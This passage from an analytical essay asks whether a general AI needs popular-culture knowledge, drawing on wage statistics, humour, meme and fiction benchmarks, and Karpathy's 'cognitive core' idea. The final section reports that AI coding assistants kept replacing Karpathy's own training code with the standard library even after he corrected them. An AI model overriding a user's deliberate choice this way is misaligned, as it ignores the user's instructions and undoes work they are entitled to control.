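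Neither measure shows how important a sector is. Rushton (2026) makes this point about public arts funding in *Culture's share of Gross Domestic Product does not matter for arts advocacy*. Supporters of the arts often mention that the sector is bigger than agriculture. Rushton replies that farming is only about 1% of GDP because farmers have become so productive, and everyone still has to eat. Likewise, entertainment's share of the economy, whether large or small, doesn't show whether a general intelligence needs cultural knowledge. It matters only if AGI is defined by how much work it can do.

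### Which jobs need cultural knowledge

Figures for an industry cover everyone who works in it, including a film studio's accountants and lighting riggers. Figures for occupations are more useful here because they group people by what they do.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026), in *Occupational Employment and Wages*, counted 155.5 million jobs in May 2025, of which 2.05 million, or 1.3%, were in arts, design, entertainment, sports and media. These jobs paid an average of $79,790 a year, compared with $69,770 for all jobs, so they accounted for about 1.5% of all wages.

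Many people in this group could do their jobs without knowing much about popular culture. The group includes 249,000 coaches and scouts, 165,000 window dressers and merchandise displayers, 46,000 technical writers and 41,000 floral designers, but only 48,000 writers and authors. A school basketball coach has to know basketball, but could do the job without following news about professional players' personal lives.

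Other jobs in the sector clearly need knowledge of popular culture. An entertainment editor, for example, has to notice when a reviewer has confused two films. The best example may be a music supervisor, who chooses existing songs for films and series, because the job consists largely of knowing songs and what people associate with them.

Some jobs outside entertainment also draw on popular culture. Marketing has 395,000 managers and 900,000 market research analysts and marketing specialists. Someone who writes advertisements for a bank needs to know when a joke is out of date, though someone who analyses the bank's customer surveys may not. Teaching and library work is far larger, with 9.1 million jobs, and teachers use songs and games their pupils know as examples. Translators have to deal with puns and catchphrases, but many work in hospitals and courts, where both are rare. Content moderators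 need to distinguish threats from quoted lyrics, but the survey doesn't count them separately.

Work can vary widely within one occupation, as it does in journalism. O*NET, the US government's database of what each occupation involves, has a single category for *News Analysts, Reporters, and Journalists*. It lists reporting on specialised fields, such as medicine, science, crime, sports and the arts, as one task, so a journalist who covers the courts is in the same category as a television critic. The page rates "getting information" as the most important activity, at 96 out of 100, and gives 85 to checking reference materials such as books and news files. Looking things up is a normal part of the job for people as well as for AI systems, but the ratings don't measure how much a critic must already know to look up the right thing.

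### What O*NET's ratings can measure

O*NET also rates how important different areas of knowledge are to each occupation, from 1 to 5, but none of the 33 areas in its *Browse by Knowledge* list is popular culture. The two nearest are fine arts, defined as the theory and techniques needed to compose, produce and perform works, and communications and media, defined as methods of producing and distributing media. Both describe craft, so a person could score highly on either without knowing of any current pop stars.

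The ratings still give some idea of scale. Singulariki is an unofficial website that combines O*NET ratings with employment figures. Its *Fine Arts* lists 33 occupations out of 894 in which fine arts knowledge is important (rated at least 3), and they employ about 0.7% of US workers. *Communications and Media* lists 131 occupations, with 9.3% of workers. By comparison, *Knowledge* lists 774 occupations for English and 496 for mathematics.

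The individual ratings don't support treating 0.7% and 9.3% as lower and upper limits for *c*. The 0.7% excludes producers and directors and video game designers, because they score only 2.8 and 2.6 for fine arts, but it includes potters and people who repair musical instruments. The 9.3% includes emergency dispatchers, who score the same as writers and authors for communications and media. It also includes 43% of insurance agency staff, a larger share than in theatre companies.

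The ratings are more useful for estimating how many entertainment workers need this kind of knowledge. In the arts, entertainment and recreation sector, which includes many workplaces besides theatres, 13.2% of workers are in occupations where knowledge of communications and media is important, and 4.5% are in occupations where knowledge of fine arts is. In television stations, 77.4% of workers are in occupations where knowledge of communications and media is important. An industry's size is therefore a poor guide to how many of its workers need to know how media or art is made, let alone how many need to know popular culture.

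### What remains without culture-dependent work

The wage figures can be used to estimate *c* for any list of occupations. The total number of jobs multiplied by the average wage gives national wages of about $10.85 trillion. The list's share is the sum of each listed occupation's jobs multiplied by its average wage, divided by that national total. Reasonable people would draw up different lists, so it helps to try three.

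The narrow list covers eleven occupations in which people work mainly with shows, music, news or their audiences: producers and directors, actors, writers and authors, editors, journalists, broadcast announcers, other disc jockeys, composers and music directors, musicians and singers, film and video editors, and art directors. Together these occupations account for about 534,000 jobs. The bureau gives only hourly pay for actors, musicians and some disc jockeys, because they rarely work full time all year. The calculation assumes that they do, which makes their share too high.

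The middle list includes the entire arts and media group, which covers florists. It also includes artists' agents, marketing specialists, and managers in marketing, advertising and public relations. The wide list adds everyone in teaching and libraries, including professors of mathematics.

Many definitions of AGI concern only mental work, and counting roofers and cooks lowers the cultural share, so the table also compares each list with a smaller total. This total, about $4.63 trillion, covers eight groups: management, business and finance, computing, engineering, science, law, education, and arts and media.

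| Occupations left out | Their wages | Share of all wages that remains | Share of wages in the eight groups that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow list | $56 billion | 99.5% | 98.8% |
| Middle list | $331 billion | 96.9% | 92.8% |
| Wide list | $946 billion | 91.3% | 79.6% |

If "most" means more than half, a system that knew nothing about popular culture would pass easily in every row. Measured against all wages, it would fail only if the wide list were nearly six times as large. It would also pass if it were barred from working in schools.

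The result is less clear for "nearly all". At a 90% threshold, the system passes on all wages, though only just with the wide list. On the eight groups, it passes with the first two lists and fails with the wide one. That failure is probably an artefact, because the eight groups leave out doctors, nurses, office clerks and sales staff, much of whose work is mental, and because it is implausible that every teacher's job depends on popular culture. At a 95% threshold, the system fails on the eight groups even with the middle list. The economic argument could therefore succeed under "nearly all", but mainly because of marketing and teaching, with little contribution from the entertainment industry.

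If the standard is "all", the system fails on every list, however short.

The survey leaves out self-employed people, who are common in the arts. NASAA's *New Data Elevate the Importance of the Arts to State Economies* makes the same criticism of the job figures in the arts account. Data USA's *Arts, design, entertainment, sports, & media occupations* gives 2.85 million workers for the group in 2024, about 39% more than the Bureau of Labor Statistics, probably because it includes the self-employed. If the missing workers earned as much on average as the others, the middle list's share of all wages would rise from 3.1% to about 3.6%. This correction is generous, because it leaves self-employed people in other occupations out of total wages, but it still doesn't change any of the verdicts on all wages.

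### Small amounts of culture in many jobs

A more serious problem is that the lists treat each job as either wholly dependent on popular culture or not dependent at all. An editor also checks grammar and chases late contributors. A nurse may calm a child by talking about a cartoon. A better formula would be

*c* = Σ(*s* × *W*) ÷ Σ*W*

where *W* is an occupation's total wages and *s* is the fraction of its work that needs popular culture. The three lists set *s* at 1 for the occupations on them and 0 for all the others.

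Nobody has measured *s*, so the values here are made up to illustrate which assumptions matter. If *s* is a quarter for the middle list and zero elsewhere, *c* falls to about 0.8%. If everyone else also spends a twentieth of their working time on things that need popular culture, such as getting a customer's joke or chatting with a patient, *c* rises by nearly 5 percentage points, about six times what the whole middle list contributes. A twentieth may well be too high for a welder or an accountant. But small amounts of cultural knowledge across the workforce could easily matter more than the entertainment industry does, so it may be a mistake to focus the economic argument on that industry.

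Care work is the obvious example. Home health and personal care aides are the largest occupation in the country, with 4.3 million jobs. They earn only $36,120 a year on average, but their combined wages are about $156 billion, almost as much as those of the entire arts and media group. Part of their job is keeping people company, and those people would often like to talk about the singers and films of their youth. An aide who doesn't know them can still ask questions and listen, as many good aides presumably do. Whether the job requires knowledge of popular culture depends on how well one expects it to be done.

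The formula also assumes that a system can do the parts of a job separately. An employer who wants to replace a whole person might reject a system that does 95% of the job but can't do the rest. By that standard, any job with an essential cultural task counts in full, and *c* could be much larger than the middle estimate. In practice, employers can often reorganise the work, for example by having one human writer check the cultural references in material from several AI systems. That would save most of the labour, but the AI still wouldn't have matched people at the whole job.

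### Use outside work

phil111's complaint about chat concerns a different kind of demand. Conversations about last night's episode don't appear in wage figures, except perhaps as a very small part of a subscription. Counting only paid work therefore leaves out much of what people might want from a general-purpose model.

Usage data could show how much AI use depends on popular culture, but only if they are sorted by area of knowledge. The Anthropic Economic Index classifies a sample of conversations with Anthropic's Claude models according to the O*NET tasks they resemble, and Singulariki has regrouped its figures by area of knowledge. Of the 131 occupations in which communications and media knowledge is important, 107 appear in the data. In the conversations matched to these occupations, people worked with Claude on the task 51.6% of the time and handed it over 33.0% of the time. Editing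 was among the more collaborative uses, with people working with Claude in 68.2% of conversations, compared with 46.2% for poets, lyricists and creative writers.

Claude evidently gets requests for the kinds of tasks that cultural workers do. But the index identifies the task and not the user's profession, so the figures don't show how people in these roles use AI, as Singulariki says they do. A request for song lyrics may come from a songwriter or from someone planning a birthday party. The categories also don't separate a poem about the sea from a parody of a television theme. The sample covers Free and Pro users of one company's chatbot, so it is a poor guide to what people ask elsewhere.

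Better usage data would show how much people want cultural knowledge, and could give companies a good commercial reason to provide it. This would support phil111's view that a product sold as general-purpose should know about popular shows, but it wouldn't by itself show that AGI requires that knowledge. People also want chatbots to be polite and quick, but a rude, slow system could still be generally intelligent.

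Very few people are paid to chat about films, partly because hardly anyone would pay a person's hourly wage for it. AI makes such conversation cheap enough to sell to millions of people, and if they pay for it, talking about films becomes economically valuable work. A definition of AGI based on today's wages would not count this value, while one based on the future value of AI services might give popular culture a much larger share. But then the standard would depend on what AI companies manage to sell, which seems an odd basis for deciding whether a system is intelligent.

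OpenAI's priorities in 2026 show how far demand can diverge from the pursuit of AGI. The company shut down its Sora video product to concentrate on its GPT series. In *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, an interview with Kantrowitz, Brockman included creative expression and entertainment among the things consumers might want from AI, but gave priority to a personal assistant and AI that can solve hard problems. Brockman expected even those two to need more computing power than OpenAI had. Sora's models were also built very differently from the GPT series, which made it expensive to develop both. OpenAI continued research on Sora for robotics and kept ChatGPT's image generation, which was very popular and ran on the GPT architecture.

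In the same interview, Brockman predicted that text models would lead to AGI, so OpenAI doesn't seem to think it needs a video entertainment product to get there. This is weak evidence about whether AGI needs cultural knowledge. Brockman denied that the decision to drop the video generator reflected the relative importance of the different uses, and gave drafting a wedding speech as one example of how people use ChatGPT. Such a speech often benefits from mentioning a song or film that the guests know. OpenAI can also stop offering a video generator and still train its GPT models on decades of writing about films.

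## Tests of AI on humour, stories and film

The economic argument assumes that work in entertainment needs cultural context. One way to test this is to give a model a cultural task, then supply the background facts and see whether it does better. If it does, it lacked knowledge, but if it still fails, it probably lacked a skill, such as seeing why two ideas clash. Missing knowledge explains many failures on jokes and memes, but far from all. In fiction, training a model on an author's prose greatly changed readers' verdicts, even though the task required no facts about the author's books.

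### Cartoons and jokes

Each week the *New Yorker* prints a cartoon without a caption and invites readers to supply one. *Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?* (Hessel, Marasović and colleagues, 2022) used 14 years of these contests to build three tests. A model had to pick the right one of five captions for a cartoon, tell a finalist from an ordinary entry, and explain why a good caption was funny.

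GPT-4, working from written descriptions of the cartoons, chose the right caption 84.5% of the time, compared with 94% for people who saw the pictures. It was slightly better than the three people tested at guessing which captions the magazine's editors had preferred, but worse at guessing what readers had liked. Judges preferred the human explanation to GPT-4's in 68% of pairs.

Lack of knowledge was probably not the main problem. Besides the descriptions, the models received links to Wikipedia pages on relevant people and things. All three judges preferred the human explanation in 39 of 130 cases, and in most of these GPT-4 had misread the scene. In one cartoon, two cavepeople in a hole look at a caveman in a cave, and the caption is about not being a fan of modern architecture. GPT-4 identified the hole as the modern architecture, a mistake that knowing more films would not have prevented.

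These results are now out of date. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025) reports that a later version, GPT-4 Turbo, could pick the funnier of two captions about 70% of the time. The benchmark therefore uses a harder test, in which a model must find a top-ten caption among captions ranked around 1,000th.

The contest is also a poor test of popular culture knowledge. One caption alludes to the primatologist Jane Goodall, but many need only ordinary English. An example in *Which LLMs Get the Joke?* (2025) shows a politician addressing woodland animals, with the caption "As a weasel, I need your vote." A reader has to know that people call politicians weasels, but this isn't the kind of knowledge phil111 asks about. *Learning to Think Like a Cartoon Captionist* (2026) treats the remaining weakness as one of skill, and trains open-weight models on the intermediate steps of working out a joke.

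Jokes about the news and celebrities are a more direct test. In *Comparing Apples to Oranges*, Loakman, Thorne and Lin (2025) asked eight models to explain 600 jokes. Half were puns. The other half were popular jokes from Reddit, 150 of which relied on real people or events. An explanation counted as good if it scored at least four out of five for both accuracy and completeness.

The topical jokes were the hardest to explain, as the researchers had predicted, but only by a small margin. In their statistical model, the odds of a good explanation were about 6% lower for topical Reddit jokes than for other Reddit jokes. Both kinds were much harder than puns that play on two meanings of one word, so most of the extra difficulty seems to come from how the Reddit jokes work, and less from the references.

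Model size mattered far more, with the odds of a good explanation about five and a half times higher for the larger version of a model than for the smaller one. One joke suggested that a detergent company could afford a Super Bowl advertisement because teenagers had started eating its product, a reference to the "Tide Pod Challenge" of 2018. The full-size versions of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.1 caught the reference, while the small versions all missed it. GPT-4o Mini explained the joke as being about teenagers who are messy eaters. That looks like a gap in knowledge, since the jokes were years older than the models' training data, but large models also reason better, and Loakman and colleagues didn't supply the missing facts to test which was the cause.

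### Memes with and without the background

Two studies from 2026 do more to separate knowledge from skill, and they point in different directions.

*MemeCULT-1K* (Dipto, Ahamed and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,000 South Asian memes in Bengali, English and Hindi. Thirteen models explained each meme twice, once from the image alone and once with a short note on the cultural background. The note helped every model. For the nine models that an AI judge scored, the average rose from 2.57 to 3.43 out of 5, and human raters also found an improvement.

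The gains were smaller for strong models, which presumably already had more of the background knowledge. Even with the same note, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored more than 4 out of 5 with human raters in each language, while Gemma 12B scored 3 or less. On English memes, the note fixed only 13% of the Gemini 2.5 Pro errors classed as gaps in cultural knowledge, and 26% of those where the model had misidentified a person or reference. These percentages are based on small numbers and vary between languages, but they suggest either that the notes often left out the fact that mattered or that the model had the fact and couldn't use it.

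Even the average improvement may be slightly overstated. The team that wrote the notes also wrote the explanations used as the standard, so a note could give away part of the joke.

*MemeBench* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) makes a stronger case that knowledge matters. It tested how well 26 models could explain 1,253 Chinese and English memes, about half of them from anime, comics and games. An explanation counted as a success only if it satisfied every item on a checklist of about 12 for that meme, covering what the picture shows, who or what it refers to, the necessary background, and how the joke works.

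One meme shows an ancient Chinese official holding an Oscar. A model described the picture correctly but interpreted it as being about political scheming. The official is Zhuge Liang, a famous strategist, mourning his rival Zhou Yu, and the joke is that his grief is a performance worthy of an award. A model that doesn't recognize the episode can't work out the joke by reasoning.

The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, fully explained 60.3% of the memes, compared with 40.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 38.3% for Claude Opus 5. All 26 models covered the picture better than the background (92.3% against 69.7% for Gemini). In a typical model, 13% of responses named the right character or work but lacked the necessary background, while only about 2% had both the name and the background but still missed the joke. Weak models seldom had both, so the 2% somewhat understates the problem of reasoning. Telling four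 of the models to reason step by step made no consistent difference, but web search improved all four models' results by a few points.

The two studies differ largely because of the memes they chose. Wang and colleagues kept only memes that required cultural knowledge, and 87% of the characters and other things mentioned appear in just one meme. Dipto and colleagues used a more ordinary mixture. They counted 34% of the memes as requiring prior cultural knowledge and 17% as requiring the viewer to recognize someone or something specific. The most common difficulty was understanding an everyday situation.

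The premise that cultural work needs cultural knowledge holds for some of that work. Moderating an anime forum takes a lot of this knowledge, and a model without it will fail however well it reasons. Writing general comedy seems to take less, judging by ordinary memes. Writing a joke also differs from explaining one, because writers can stick to subjects they know.

### Fiction

The most informative study of AI writing is *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025). It compared 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Both the writers and the models had to write up to 450 words in the style of one of 50 well-known authors, such as Han Kang or Salman Rushdie. The instructions included 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and a detailed account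 of what should happen in the excerpt.

The researchers then trained a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. They cut the books into short passages, had GPT-4o describe the content of each one, and trained that author's copy to turn the description back into the passage. They left out the passages that the writers and models would later be asked to imitate.

Readers compared a human excerpt with an AI excerpt without knowing which was which. Some of the readers were the 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and the rest were 516 people with college degrees. Chakrabarty and colleagues report the results as odds ratios, meaning the odds that readers chose the AI excerpt divided by the odds that they chose the human one. If AI wins a share *p* of the comparisons, this ratio is

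(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*))²

and the square makes modest preferences look large. A ratio of 1.87, for example, means that AI won 58% of the time. The table gives both figures. The percentages for prompted models are worked out from the ratios with this formula.

| Who judged, and what | Prompted models: odds ratio (AI's share) | GPT-4o trained on the author: odds ratio (AI's share) |
|---|---|---|
| Expert readers, closeness to the author's style | 0.16 (29%) | 8.16 (74%) |
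| Expert readers, quality of writing | 0.13 (27%) | 1.87 (58%) |
| General readers, closeness to the author's style | 1.06 (51%) | 16.65 (80%) |
| General readers, quality of writing | 1.82 (57%) | 5.42 (70%) |

The experts clearly preferred human writing to that of the prompted models, but preferred the specially trained models' writing to that of humans. General readers already preferred the prompted models' writing to the professionals', and the training strengthened that preference. In a *New York Times* quiz that Chakrabarty and colleagues cite, 54% of more than 86,000 readers also preferred the AI passages.

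The models gained exposure to a body of work, which is different from being able to recall facts about it, so this result doesn't prove that a writer needs cultural knowledge. Nobody had to remember a plot or a character's name, because the instructions supplied the content. The prompted models could presumably have answered plenty of questions about Salman Rushdie, yet experts still disliked their prose. Training changed how the models wrote. The trained models' excerpts overlapped very little with the wording of the originals, so they weren't simply repeating memorized sentences. Results were also no better for authors with more text to train on, though one might expect them to be if the benefit came from accumulating facts.

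Another possible explanation is that the training mostly removed bad habits. Prompted models used a lot of clichés, which accounted for some of the experts' dislike of text that an AI detector could identify. The detector flagged 97% of the excerpts before training and 3% after. Training on any good novelist's books might have removed GPT-4o's chatbot manner. Repeating the comparison with a model trained on a different author from the one it was imitating would help to settle this. The improvement in style probably did depend on the particular author, since readers were comparing each excerpt with a passage that the author had written.

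The study also can't show that broad exposure is unnecessary, because GPT-4o had already been trained on an enormous amount of text before it was trained on one novelist's books. A model trained only on code and textbooks might have learned much less from the same books. However, the extra training was cheap, with a median cost of $81 per author, including producing 100,000 words. A system that could train itself this way whenever a job required it wouldn't need to learn every author's style beforehand.

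These results don't address phil111's complaint about factual errors in stories, because the study's instructions prevented such errors. The excerpts were also too short to show whether an AI can keep a plot and its characters consistent for hundreds of pages, as a novelist must.

### Whether knowing everything makes writing dull

Some people have the opposite worry, that a model which knows about everything will write like nobody in particular. In *Commodity Intelligence*, Venkatesh Rao describes using a Claude model and his older essays to build a chatbot that was meant to talk like him. The bot was "boringly omniscient and tasteless", and would discuss at length subjects that Rao knows nothing about and would normally avoid. He improved it by adding filters based on his ignorance and indifference.

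This is one person's experience with one bot, but it is believable. Columnists and comic characters are interesting partly because of what they don't care about. Sitcom characters are often funny because they have missed something that everyone else knows.

It is a weak argument against storing the knowledge, though. Rao's filters stopped the bot from using the model's knowledge but didn't remove it. The specially trained copies of GPT-4o started with the same general knowledge as the prompted version and still imitated individual authors well. So the blandness seems to come from how a model uses its knowledge, and a scriptwriter who has to write for ten different characters would still want that knowledge.

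### Following a film for the first time

Reviews, plot summaries and fan sites have covered every famous film so thoroughly that a model could answer most questions about *The Godfather* from text alone, even if it couldn't follow a film. With a new film, it has to work out who the characters are, what they want and why a scene is funny.

*AVMeme Exam* (2026), a test using sound and video memes, shows how easily recall can be mistaken for understanding. Accuracy rose by about 10% when the question included the meme's name, because models could recall many of the answers from their training text without understanding the clip. The film test in *A Definition of AGI* has the same problem, since a model trained on text about the plot of *Wicked* might pass without processing the film. The AVMeme result also means that models failed on some unnamed clips because they didn't recognise them, even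 though they had the relevant knowledge.

Gary Marcus has made unseen films part of a bet with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI. They agreed on ten tasks in December 2024, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*. If AI can do at least eight of the tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If it can't, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. At these ten-to-one odds, the bet favours Brundage on average only if the chance of AI succeeding is above 91%.

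Four of the tasks concern stories:

- Watch a mainstream film the system hasn't seen, without reading reviews. It has to follow the plot twists, "know when to laugh", summarize the film without spoilers or inventions, and answer questions about the characters' conflicts and motives.
- Read new mainstream novels and reliably answer the same sort of questions, going beyond the literal text where ordinary people would.
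- Write "Pulitzer-caliber books", both fiction and non-fiction, with little or no human involvement.
- Write "Oscar-caliber screenplays", again with little or no human involvement.

The other tasks are writing obituaries, learning new video games, drafting legal briefs, writing long programs without bugs, making major scientific discoveries and converting mathematical proofs into symbolic form. Brundage wins the bet if a system completes eight of the ten tasks, so the system doesn't need to win an Oscar or a Pulitzer, but it does need to complete at least two of the four story tasks. This requirement matters for the definition of AGI because both men agree that completing eight tasks would be strong evidence of general intelligence.

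None of the tasks is a quiz about existing culture, but the rules allow people to adapt a system to each task within reason, using roughly a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of work. The reason given is that nobody expects a human to write a great screenplay "without having ever seen a movie". Training a model on a collection of screenplays would probably be allowed.

The bet is still open, and the panel of judges that will decide it hasn't ruled on anything yet. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Marcus (2026), who is a party to the bet, wrote in September that the number of tasks AI had solved "still looks to be approximately zero". AI has continued to improve since then. An early forecast on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. The same page gave AI a 99% chance of being able to answer questions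 reliably about a novel before 2030, so the forecasters apparently had much more doubt about the harder tasks than about this one.

A system with no knowledge of popular culture might do better at the film task than at memes, because a two-hour film has time to introduce its characters, while a meme only works if people already know them. Parodies and sequels would be exceptions, since they also rely on knowledge of earlier works.

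### Whose popular culture

The best evidence that models are weak on popular culture outside English comes from *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (Mosolova and Seddah, 2026), which tested 30 open-weight models on multiple-choice questions that people had written for quiz nights. A set of 3,300 questions exists in six European languages, and another 5,340 are in French only. Guessing would score 25%. On the shared set, the models averaged 51% in English and French, 47% in Italian, 46% in German and Spanish, and 45% in Dutch.

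The models did well on history, geography and mathematics but much worse on celebrities, music, films and news, as phil111 had complained. All 30 gave the correct diameter of a golden sphere in the Indian town of Auroville, but only four correctly identified what is on the pin that Katniss, the heroine of *The Hunger Games*, gets from a merchant. The study didn't include the big commercial models.

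A model could also answer the same question differently in another language. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 scored 52% in English and 44% in Spanish on identical questions. A bilingual person who knows who sang a song generally knows it in both languages, but whether a model knows it may depend on the language of the question.

The gap is wider for Chinese internet culture. In Wang and colleagues' study, Gemini 3.1 Pro fully explained 76.7% of the English memes but 49.9% of the Chinese ones. It described the Chinese pictures nearly as well as the English ones, and most of the difference came from identifying characters and knowing the background. Models made in China also did worse on the Chinese memes. The two sets come from different websites, and the Chinese one has more anime and games, so language may not be the cause.

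Any requirement that an AGI know popular culture would have to specify which culture. It could cover only what people know internationally, but that would leave out about half of the references in the South Asian memes that Dipto and colleagues studied. They classified the references by how widely people would understand them, and found that 48% were international, 51% national and about 1% regional.

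The alternative is to require an AGI to know what people in each country know, but much of that is hard to collect. *SemEval-2026 Task 7* (2026), a competition on everyday knowledge in different languages and cultures, recruited local speakers to help create its data, partly because sources such as Wikipedia often leave out daily life. A model can't learn something from text, or find it with a search engine, if nobody has written it down.

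A more sensible requirement would depend on the audience. Someone who writes jokes for Bengali cricket fans has to know Bengali cricket but doesn't need to have heard of *Friends*.

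## Whether looking facts up can replace knowing them

The last step of the economic argument is that a model must store cultural knowledge because looking it up is not good enough. This looks wrong for direct questions, which a small model with a search engine can answer about as well as a large one. The claim is more plausible for long stories and for allusions that don't name their source, but there is much less evidence either way for those cases.

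### The case for a small model that looks things up

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, has argued for years that models should remember less. In a July 2024 remark that Simon Willison reposted on his blog, Karpathy said models are so large because their training is wasteful. He compared pretraining to a closed-book exam on reciting arbitrary passages of the internet, which makes models learn a great deal that nobody needs. In his view, developers can't easily leave this material out, because demonstrations of thinking are "entangled" with knowledge in the training text. For example, a forum post that works out why a car won't start also contains many facts about that car.

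Karpathy's remedy was to have each model help rewrite the training text for the next one, until the result was a "perfect training set". Models would therefore have to get larger before they could get smaller. He argued that even GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, would be strong by 2024 standards if it were trained on such a set, though it might do slightly worse on the MMLU because it wouldn't remember all of its chemistry.

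Andrej Karpathy's goal is what he calls a cognitive core. *Andrej Karpathy on LLM cognitive deficits* quotes his definition of it as a model with a few billion parameters that "maximally sacrifices encyclopedic knowledge for capability". He explained the idea more fully to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He said that pretraining does two unrelated things, giving a model knowledge and making it intelligent by teaching it general procedures, such as how to continue a pattern it has just seen. "You don't need or want the knowledge," he said, and he suspected that it holds models back on tasks unlike anything on the internet.

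Karpathy said that people are bad at memorizing, which forces them to look for general patterns, whereas a model can recite a random sequence after seeing it once or twice. He wanted models to have less memory "so that they have to look things up".

Karpathy guessed that a core would need about a billion parameters, against roughly a trillion for the leading models of the time. He thought that in 20 years a model of that size could hold a productive conversation, recognize when it didn't know a fact and look it up. But when Patel suggested that the core could be far smaller, Karpathy replied that "you want the model to have some knowledge". He said a model that looked everything up couldn't think in its head, so it would need a basic curriculum, without the esoteric facts.

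It isn't clear which side of that line popular culture falls on. The cast of *Friends* isn't on any school curriculum, but it isn't esoteric either. Karpathy's definition of AGI makes the question harder to avoid. He still uses one he remembers from OpenAI's early days, a system that can do "any economically valuable task at human performance or better". Because this covers every economically valuable task, a cognitive core would have to write comedy as well as comedians do to qualify, and its tools would have to supply whatever comedians know.

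The most concrete argument for looking facts up is that it improves accuracy. Karpathy describes what a model learned in training as a "hazy recollection" of something it read a year ago. Text in the context window, which holds everything available to the model while it works, is more like working memory. A model's answer to a question about a book will be roughly right from training alone, but much better if the model is given the relevant chapter.

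Patel put numbers on the difference, using the version of Meta's Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, which learned from about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). If each parameter takes up 16 bits, the model has

70 × 10⁹ × 16 ÷ (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 0.07 bits

of storage for each token it read in training. For each token in its context window it uses about 320 kilobytes, which is some 35 million times as much. This compares storage space and not useful information, since no single word contains 320 kilobytes of information. Still, it helps explain why a model can quote a page in front of it and garble one it saw in training.

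### Altman's ideal

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described a similar idea to an audience in 2025. According to the transcript in Sequoia's *Sam Altman of OpenAI on Building the ‘Core AI Subscription’*, he said the ideal is "a very tiny reasoning model with a trillion tokens of context", including every conversation a user has had and every book and email they have read. The model would never be retrained. Altman was answering a question about customization, so he was concerned more with a model's knowledge of its user than with its knowledge of the world.

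Windows Central's *In Sam Altman's world, the perfect AI* quotes a broader version from Altman in June 2025, in which the tiny model has superhuman reasoning and "access to every tool you can possibly imagine". The article also shows a social media post that shared the clip and added that the model doesn't need to contain the knowledge. Altman doesn't say this in the words the article quotes, but it is a fair reading of them.

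If its context holds everything a user has watched and read, a system like this has access to all the films and songs that the user knows. It would also be large. At Llama 3's 320 kilobytes per token, a trillion tokens would take up 320 petabytes, over two million times as much space as the 70-billion-parameter model itself. Some newer designs need much less per token, and Altman said that nobody can build his ideal today. But it would be odd to cite such a system as evidence that an AGI can do without knowledge, when nearly all of it would consist of stored text.

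### Their positions in 2026

Neither man seems to have abandoned the idea. Karpathy still expected much smaller models that keep the cognitive core and specialize in particular tasks when he appeared on the podcast No Priors in March 2026, according to the transcript in Versolexis' *Andrej Karpathy on code agents, autoresearch and the loopy era of AI*. He conceded that he hadn't seen much of this yet. AI companies don't know what their users will ask, so they put everything into one model. He added that developers still lack good ways to change a model's parameters without damaging its other abilities.

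Altman's remarks from January 2026 are compatible with the tiny model and its trillion tokens, though they may look like a change of mind. He admitted that OpenAI had "screwed up" the writing of GPT-5.2 by putting most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering. Futurism's *Regression to Mean* quotes his explanation that "sometimes we focus on one thing and neglect another". Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman admits GPT-5.2’s writing quality was “screwed up” by OpenAI* reports his view that the future will mostly be about "very good general purpose models", and that even models built for coding should write well. Altman is arguing against narrow models here, and he does not address where a general-purpose model should keep its facts.

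In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), wrote in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the intelligence of modern AI comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data, and that other techniques mostly harness it. If so, a model has to be trained on a great deal of data before it can reason well. Karpathy could agree, since he expects a large model to learn from that data first and then train a small one. Pachocki also published figures showing that OpenAI's models have become better at predicting text, with progress since early 2026 about seven times faster than before. However, the text came from OpenAI's own codebase (Cotra and Denain, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*), so the figures can't show whether the models also learned more about anything else.

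Karpathy's belief in better training data has held up fairly well. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with different combinations of old and new methods and data. Data improvements between 2019 and 2025 made training 12 times more efficient, while model improvements made it 3.7 times more efficient. But the benchmarks were fairly easy and mostly multiple choice, so the result doesn't distinguish better reasoning from better knowledge.

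### Whether thinking needs knowledge

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, predicts that the cognitive core hypothesis is wrong. He accepts that carrying unneeded information uses computing power, and that the smallest sufficient knowledge base is best for many tasks, but he rejects the idea that knowledge gets in the way. He imagines a version of himself who is just as clever in the abstract but knows far less, and thinks this person "would effectively be kind of dumb", giving young people as an example.

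The thought experiment is persuasive about people, but the ignorant Mowshowitz has no search engine. With one that worked in a fraction of a second, he would seem much less dumb, at least when he knew what to look for. Mowshowitz's prediction refers to both knowledge and "access to diverse context", and good retrieval might provide that context. He doesn't expect a single model with a billion parameters to be good at every kind of conversation, though it might handle simple things on a phone.

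Mowshowitz also questions the analogy with human memory. Some people with exceptional memories struggle to pick out what matters, but he would like to remember more, and he notes that star athletes can recount old games play by play. Their memory for detail doesn't seem to hurt their judgement. But they are experts remembering their own field, which isn't much like a coding model retaining facts about sitcoms.

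One of Karpathy's experiences supports the claim that memory can interfere. While writing nanochat, a minimal copy of ChatGPT, he replaced a standard piece of training software with his own version, and AI assistants kept trying to put the standard one back. Mowshowitz, who has noticed the same habit, thinks it is reasonable for a model to assume that people use the standard software, but not to keep assuming it after someone corrects it. This seems right, and it suggests that a model could keep its memory, instead of being reduced to a cognitive core, if it reliably gave the text it was reading priority over what it remembered.

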